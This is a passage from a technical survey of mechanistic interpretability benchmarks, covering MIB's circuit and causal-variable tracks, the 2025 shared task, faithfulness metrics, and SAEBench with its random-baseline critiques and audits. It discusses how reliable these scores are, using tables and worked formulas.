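CPR suits someone who wants the parts of a network that make it do a task well, while CMD suits someone who wants to explain all of the network's behavior on the task, including the parts that hold it back. These goals require different circuits, and the published scores seem to come from different circuits too. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one method has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. No single curve can produce both, because a curve that averages 1.85 must be at least 0.85 away from 1 on average. A likely reason for the mismatch is that keeping only the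 connections with the most positive scores gives a circuit that overshoots the full network's performance, while keeping the largest scores of either sign retains the connections that work against the answer.

### Which circuit finders led

The table shows some of the baseline results on the private test sets. For the model with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, and higher is better. The other columns give CMD, where lower is better. "EAP" is edge attribution patching, and the two "EAP-IG" versions average its gradients along a path, one between two inputs and the other between two sets of internal activations.

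| Method | Known circuit | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
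| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

All the methods do far better than random. Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging gradients beats plain attribution patching, that choosing single connections beats choosing whole components, and that counterfactual activations work better than other replacements. UGS, which learns a mask over the network, also does well. They take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field.

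These rules have exceptions. On the hard ARC questions with Llama-3.1, plain EAP had a lower CMD than either version with averaged gradients. On the multiple-choice questions, a method that scores whole components had the highest CPR of the listed baselines for both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87).

The ranking also differs on the model with a known circuit, where EAP with mean values beat EAP with counterfactual values. In every other column, EAP with mean values had the worse CMD. The known-circuit result comes from one small model on one task, so it can't overturn the others. But it is the only column that compares a circuit with the correct one, while the others measure how well a circuit performs in one kind of test.

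### Finding a causal variable

In the variable track, the experimenter starts with a causal model, which is a proposed account of how the language model solves the task. For addition, the causal model includes a variable for whether to carry a one. The method being tested has to find the features in the language model that hold this variable. The benchmark then swaps those features in the language model and the variable in the causal model, and checks whether the two models give the same output. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of tests in which they do.

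The sum 13 + 25 is 38 and needs no carrying, while 17 + 26 is 43 and carries a one. If the experimenter replaces only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the causal model adds one to the tens digit and outputs 48. The language model should then also answer 48, even though that is wrong for both sums. A method that copied everything about the second sum would produce 43 and fail.

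The two variables in the multiple-choice task are the position of the right option in the list and the letter that the model outputs. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Option's position | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
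| Mask on neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Mask on principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Full replacement | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

"Neurons" here means the raw dimensions of an activation. DAS scored highest on all six variables for Llama-3.1, and on every variable for Gemma-2 except the carry. On the carry, DAS averaged 31 and the mask on neurons averaged 33, and no method scored above 44 in its best layer.

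Averaged across layers, SAE features scored lower than neurons in all twelve combinations of model and variable with results for both. The means over those twelve were about 68 for DAS, 61 for neurons, 56 for SAE features and 48 for full replacement of the activation. *MIB* notes one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE features scored 72 at their best layer and neurons scored 71 at theirs. On the country variable in Gemma-2, SAE features averaged 49, the same as full replacement.

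This is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than RAVEL's original result, because a mask trained on swaps now selects SAE units and neurons in the same way. DAS still learns its directions from the labelled variable, but nobody trained the neurons to represent these variables. However, the result covers only a handful of variables and particular autoencoders, and Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder scores varied widely, from close to the best method to close to the worst.

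A method can score highly in its best layer without isolating a variable. For the answer letter, full replacement reached 100 per cent in its best layer for both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, because copying the entire activation also copies the letter once the model has computed it. Scores for the position of the option distinguish the methods better.

### The 2025 competition

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened the benchmark to outside teams. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track.

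Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best version averages the scores from three forms of EAP with those from a slower method that learns a mask, starting from EAP's scores to save time. They entered results for three of the eleven combinations of model and task, and had the highest CPR or tied for it on all three. On the indirect-object task, their CPR was 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 2.30 and 1.63 for the best listed baselines. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, from 1.16 to 1.19.

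Nikankin and colleagues, whose team included two of the competition's organisers, changed how a circuit finder selects connections after scoring them. The same connection could score positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive connections and used an optimiser to choose the set as a whole. Arad and colleagues suggest that this works as regularisation, because it removes components with strong but inconsistent effects.

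The gains were modest. Nikankin and colleagues beat the best listed baseline's CMD in two of the nine combinations they entered, each time by 0.01. On the multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the indirect-object task, their CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. They also note that they didn't measure running time, so a slightly better score may have required far more computation.

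On several tasks CMD is already so close to zero that there is little room to improve. CPR has no such limit, but a rise from 2.30 to 2.43 moves the circuits even further from GPT-2's behavior. That rise is progress only if the goal is to find the parts that help most with the task.

The variable track produced larger gains. The winning team added non-linear steps to DAS during training. One version used only tanh, a function that squeezes large values towards 1 or −1, and the other also used a small neural network. For Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It didn't help with the carry, where it scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54. Adding the network made little difference except on the position of the multiple-choice option, where the score changed by a few points.

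Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer may be flexible enough to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain, in which case the featurizer would be computing the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues have examined this possibility mathematically. The simpler version did about as well, which is mildly reassuring, but neither score shows that the model uses what the featurizer found.

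Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, which stayed open after the competition. An unofficial tracker, Wizwand's *circuit localization*, lists a later method, GIM, with a CPR of 2.52 on the multiple-choice questions and 2.36 on the easy ARC questions, compared with the competition's highest scores of 1.87 and 1.70. The GIM scores need checking against the original papers, and a higher CPR may again reflect more overshoot.

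### What replaces the missing parts

An experimenter testing a circuit can replace activations in the rest of the network with zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from another prompt (called resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this choice and several others can greatly change a circuit's score. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested circuits in the same way.

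Miller and colleagues' main case was the original circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they replaced whole components with averages at specific positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the score rose to a median well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they replaced whole components with resampled activations rather than averages, and when they replaced activations at every position. They found the overshoot especially worrying because replacing connections at specific positions matches the proposed circuit most closely.

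The score also depends on whether percentages are taken before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 4 on two prompts, while the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 200 and 50, which average to 125 per cent. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by taking percentages first. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. An average near 100 per cent can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

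The choice of replacement value also affects which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with the Tracr program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far. One connection carries information from the input to an attention head, but the head uses only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros erases the positions. The correct circuit therefore includes the connection when the test uses zeros but not when it resamples.

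Earlier researchers had tested methods that relied on resampling against the zero-based circuit, and the methods had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the resampling test and had all three methods score connections, every method found the circuit perfectly. They think neither circuit is correct in general. Zeros suit a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while averages suit one who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know what determines which name GPT-2 outputs.

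MIB makes comparisons fairer by using counterfactual activations to test every method. But this choice may partly explain why EAP has a lower CMD with counterfactual values than with mean values, since the counterfactual version estimates the effect of the same replacement that the benchmark later applies. This explanation would also fit the results on the model with a known circuit, where the order of the two versions is reversed.

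### When the better circuit scores lower

Even with the replacement fixed, a higher score may not identify the better of two circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does on the ten InterpBench circuits mentioned earlier and on four circuits that researchers had found by hand in pretrained language models. One of these four, Greater-Than, completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

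They measured faithfulness by how close the circuit's probabilities, *p<sub>S</sub>*, are to those of the intact model, *p<sub>M</sub>*:

$$F(S)=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

They then measured *Q* on separate prompts. *Q* is the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the model's, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, *Q* is instead the percentage of years that are late enough. Two circuits of equal size count as misranked if the one with the higher *Q* has the lower *F*. Uninformative scores would misrank about half of all pairs, ignoring ties.

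To test the faithfulness score without using a circuit finder, Geng and colleagues made variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its parts for parts outside it. For Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4 per cent of the pairs of variants with resampling but 53.4 per cent with zeros, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

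Zeros sometimes did better than averages. For indirect objects, comparisons between the original circuit and its variants went wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases with zeros and 33.9 per cent with averages.

Geng and colleagues then ran four circuit finders 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks. The last column shows how many percentage points of *Q* a user would lose, on average, in the pairs misranked under resampling.

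| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

Up to a quarter of pairs are misranked, but the losses under resampling are small. Each circuit was run on 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so when each prompt has a single answer, there are 300 answers in total. A loss of one percentage point is three answers, and chance alone will reverse the ranking of some pairs this close.

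*F* and *Q* can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008 but picks the wrong name. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 picks the right name but has a divergence of 0.49. The second circuit is better by *Q*, but the first matches the model much more closely. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference and ask whether it leads to substantial losses in practice.

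Among the edited variants of the four hand-found circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling involved a loss of at least five points. With zeros instead of resampling, 10,607 of 16,234 did. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem either. On circuits from the four finders, the logit difference misranked 16.4 per cent of pairs under resampling, and the divergence misranked 18.0 per cent. MIB also uses the logit difference, so its scores may have the same weakness. But these rates don't transfer directly, because MIB compares methods using circuits of nine sizes for each, and some of the errors may cancel out.

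Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still take input from the parts outside it. When those inputs come from another prompt, the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model, and these conditions may impair one circuit more than another. To test this, the team took 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied, without changing the circuits. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the same set worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

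The search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which makes a high success rate less surprising. Confirming each set on new prompts rules out simple overfitting, but running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoring signals helps the better circuit in particular or just makes rankings easy to flip. Geng and colleagues also caution that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so they don't offer restoration as a new way to score circuits.

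Their standard for a better circuit has a similar limitation, because *Q* is measured under resampling. A circuit that performs well with resampled activations can get a high *Q* without being the mechanism the model normally uses. One circuit found by hand, which completes the documentation of Python functions, had a *Q* of only 34 per cent, and circuits from three of the four finders scored slightly higher on average. The finders may have improved on the human analysis, or they may have found circuits better suited to the test. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works.

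## Testing sparse autoencoders: SAEBench and its audits

RAVEL and MIB test SAEs on a few concepts that researchers chose in advance. But an SAE may have 65,000 units, and its users need to know whether those units generally match concepts the model uses, even though nobody has a list of those concepts.

### Why accurate rebuilding is not enough

Without such a list, researchers have mostly judged SAEs by the quantities they train them on. A standard SAE turns the activations *x* into unit values *h*, then rebuilds the activations as *x̂*:

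$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D h+b_D,\qquad \mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 .$$

The SAE's encoder determines when each unit is active, and its decoder gives each unit a direction to add to the reconstructed activations. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on active units.

Researchers usually report how accurate the rebuilding is for a given L0, the average number of active units per token. One measure of accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for guessing the average every time. Another, loss recovered, puts the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measures its error *H*\* in predicting the next token. It compares this with the error for the original activations, *H*<sub>orig</sub>, and for zeros, *H*₀:

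$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

If the three errors are 2.8, 2.5 and 10, the SAE recovers 7.2/7.5, or 96 per cent.

An SAE can score well on all of these measures without explaining anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited units could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit. It would need a separate unit for each activation vector, which would make it only a list of the data.

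The penalty on active units can also distort concepts. If an SAE has one unit for "pig" and one for "mammal", both are active on a text about pigs. The SAE can reduce the penalty by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, so that only one is active. This is called feature absorption, and it leaves units with arbitrary gaps. For example, a unit for "starts with S" may respond to 95 per cent of such words and miss the rest.

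### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench scores an SAE on eight metrics, including loss recovered. Two others measure whether single units match concepts a person would recognise.

- **Automated interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the unit, and the score is its accuracy over 1,000 random units. Ten of the 14 texts are random, so if none of these activate the unit, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71 per cent.
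- **Sparse probing.** For a concept such as "this text is in French", the experimenter picks the *k* units whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those units alone. There are 35 such tasks, and most of the analysis uses *k* = 1.

A third metric measures absorption on first letters. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on the raw activations to find the direction for "starts with S", identify the SAE's main unit or units for that letter, and measure how much each active unit contributes along that direction. If the main unit contributes 1 for the word "short" and other units contribute a total of 3, the absorption for that word is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The benchmark reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better. With the default settings, any other active unit with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, whether or not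 it is related to spelling.

The other four metrics measure the effect of changing the units. For RAVEL, the experimenter trains a mask on both of that benchmark's goals to select which units to swap. For unlearning, the experimenter finds units that are active on dangerous biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and sets them to negative values. The best SAE is the one that most reduces the model's accuracy on biology questions while keeping at least 99 per cent accuracy on unrelated questions that the model could already answer.

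Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose that every professor in its training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. On a balanced set of texts it gets 60 per cent right, while a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95. The experimenter finds the 20 SAE units that matter most for predicting gender and sets them to zero, which raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 81. The score is the share of the gap that this closes:

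$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}=\frac{81-60}{95-60}=0.6 .$$

An SAE that mixed gender and profession in the same units would score lower, because zeroing those units would also remove information about profession. If gender were spread over hundreds of units, zeroing 20 would leave most of the bias in place.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The experimenter trains a probe for each class *j*, with accuracy *A<sub>j</sub>*, then zeroes the units most relevant to class *i* and measures the new accuracy *A<sub>i,j</sub>*:

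$$S_{\text{TPP}}=\underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

If zeroing the units for "dentist" costs the dentist probe 20 points and the other probes 2 points each, the score for that class is 0.18. (The formula printed in "SAEBench" has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.)

### More units, worse separation

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

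The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active units. The original ReLU type relies on the penalty in the loss. TopK keeps only the *k* largest units for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more units than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild the activations from its first few units alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages it to put general concepts first.

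On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at common L0 values, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction and on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but they had the best one-unit probing scores when L0 was above 200.

Increasing the number of units improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every type of SAE. But it also worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR for most of the other types, probably because larger SAEs split one concept among many specialised units. A researcher who measured only reconstruction accuracy would have missed these declines.

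The results also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. They don't combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks, so a high rank among SAEs doesn't mean an SAE is the best tool.

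### SAEs trained on an untrained network

The randomisation tests of 2018 compared saliency maps for trained and random networks, and the same control can be applied to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAEs also find seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers.

Karvonen and colleagues followed this up by training one set of SAEs on the finished Pythia-1B model and another on the same model before its first training step. The SAEs from the finished model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but much higher on sparse probing and SCR. On those two metrics, the SAEs from the untrained model did about as well as a probe on the raw activations, or worse.

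TPP gave the opposite result, with higher scores for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the metric measures drops in probe accuracy and the probes on the random model are much less accurate to begin with.

A random network still turns different words into different activations. Probes on its raw activations reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for the trained model. A unit can therefore track a word or topic, and be described accurately, in a network that has learned nothing. A high interpretability score shows that people can say which texts activate a unit, but not that the unit reflects something the network learned.

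### Partly random SAEs

Another control leaves the language model alone and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the units' directions are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only when the units are active. If this SAE gets a high score, the score doesn't require learned directions.
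- In the frozen encoder, each unit responds to a random projection of the activations. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder. A high score here doesn't require learned patterns of activity.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A high score doesn't require directions far from that starting point.

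The third baseline was based on an observation about ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, even though most of its directions had hardly changed from their starting points.

The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | RAVEL |
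|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability (0.87 in the paper's summary), and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Half of the test texts activated the unit, so guessing would score about 0.5.

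Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing the metrics, not SAEs in general.

"Match" is too strong for these results, because the two closest comparisons come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained SAE, but only 0.55 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, but 0.66 on probing. Across two types of SAE and three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-unit probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With five-unit probing, the best baseline in the table has an error rate of 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the trained SAE.

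The RAVEL results from the other two layers add little. The fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Changing nothing scores about 0.5, so the baselines may be matching an SAE that had barely any effect.

### How random the baselines are

The baselines are also less random than their name suggests. For the frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues used the version that scored best overall. It draws directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so directions along which the activations vary a lot are more likely. When directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, though the probing score hardly changed.

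The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. A direction with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start *r* has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where training can choose any perpendicular direction *u*. If *u* points towards a real feature, *d* has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The "nearly random" unit can therefore be some thirty times better aligned with the feature than chance would make it.

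Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a unit that points exactly at the feature, but not one that partly aligns with it. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with the feature, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-unit probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

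A second problem is that freezing the decoder can't directly affect some of the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each unit was active on the same texts as before but had another unit's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to give the same L0. He ran both on a reduced version of SAEBench, in which SCR and TPP zeroed ten units.

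| SAE | Probing, five units | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random throughout | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores, because both metrics depend only on when units are active. Two of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines have a fully trained encoder, which is the half of the SAE that these metrics measure. The frozen encoder is the fairer control here, and it did worse. Only about 30 per cent of its units scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

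The fully random SAE scored below the trained one on every metric, so the metrics are sensitive to training. But its probing score of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak, working SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is also close to the 0.71 a judge could get by always answering "no".

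The experiments with frozen parts therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A good probing or interpretability score is not evidence that an SAE's directions are right. This matters because people rely on those directions when they use a unit to steer a model or describe its computation.

### Synthetic data with known features

Checking the directions themselves requires data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 units, one for each feature, and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some unit's direction.

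When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

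One could object that the features in this setting are unfairly crowded. Based on the distribution of angles between random directions, a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.36. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports about 0.15 for its own data, roughly what its authors would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. TopK solved the equal-frequency task almost perfectly, so crowding can't excuse the other three's results on it. Crowding may explain more of the failure on rare features, where TopK also missed over half.

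SynthSAEBench is a larger and more realistic set of synthetic data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each activation vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions *d<sub>i</sub>* plus a constant:

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i+b .$$

Only about 34 of the weights *c<sub>i</sub>* are nonzero at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the features are arranged in 128 family trees. In such a tree, for example, "golden retriever" could be active only if "dog" is, and never together with "poodle". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 units, fewer than the number of features, because a real model probably also has more features than any SAE has units.

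They use two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between units and features paired one to one. The F1 score measures how well a unit's activity matches the presence of its feature. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the unit is active) and recall (how often the unit is active when the feature is present). A unit with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

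Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly, much as on SAEBench. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the known labels reached 0.97. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active units one after another, were best at reconstruction but poor at finding the features. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at finding the features, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

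Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the artificial setting as a minimum test, the same defense given for Tracr and InterpBench. SAEs assume that concepts are linear directions, and in this setting they are by construction, so a type of SAE that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real model. They accept that success is weaker evidence than failure, since some real concepts may not be linear and nobody knows how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them.

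Failure can also depend on how a team trains the SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last on feature recovery, the reverse of its position in the original results. The teams used different training settings and slightly different metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also changed part of the Matryoshka training loss so that fewer units stopped responding. A ranking of SAE types from one set of training runs is therefore only weak evidence about the types themselves.

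### How reliable the scores are

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in three ways. One of the six is sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its probes more carefully.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the standard deviation *s*, he calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is probably real:

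$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s .$$

For one-unit probing, *s* was 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and their trained SAE was smaller, at 0.03. They averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but training a new SAE for each run adds variation. The threshold was 0.004 for both RAVEL and one-unit sae-probes. TPP was the noisiest. When it zeroed ten units, its scores averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

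The second check followed SAEs through training, on the assumption that a good metric should rise as an SAE improves. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and saved 28 checkpoints of each. With 500 units zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell during training. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs when only ten units were zeroed.

He then trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed in only one setting, three times each. SAE developers typically compare variants this similar. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On several metrics, including one-unit probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

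For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and tested whether each metric ranked them in the same order as their true quality. He couldn't do this for automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model. To calculate the rank correlations with MCC shown in the table, he added three damaged SAEs and a perfect one. The probing row covers tasks about a single feature that the SAEs should have learned.

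| Metric | Few units | More units | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 units) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 units) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 units) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did fairly well, although with 16 units nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, which makes it hard to distinguish between them. With ten units, TPP was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. SCR looked acceptable with ten units, but it ranked the perfect SAE, whose units were exactly the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more units, better SAEs tended to score worse.

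Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, since it failed every check. The case against SCR with ten units is less clear, because its noise is moderate and its correlation with MCC was 0.65. But that correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when he changed the synthetic data, and a user working with a real model can't know which version of the data resembles it. SAEBench's main SCR and TPP results come from zeroing 20 units, which is between the settings he examined most closely.

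The training checks in the audit used only one language model, and with three runs per variant, it is hard to tell real differences from chance. The audit's comparison with true quality also depends on synthetic data that Chanin helped design.

These findings weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs but don't overturn it. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics in SAEBench. The audit rejects two of these and finds a third, one-unit probing, too noisy for comparing similar SAEs. It excludes the fourth, absorption, because that metric tests for one specific fault. The fifth, RAVEL, had low noise and distinguished between similar variants, but nobody has checked it against known features.

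SynthSAEBench provides separate support for Matryoshka SAEs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cited its agreement with SAEBench about these SAEs as evidence that their data were realistic. Each benchmark is therefore part of the evidence for the other. The fall in SCR and TPP during training avoids this circularity because Chanin measured it on a real language model.

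## Models with planted behaviours, and tests of practical use

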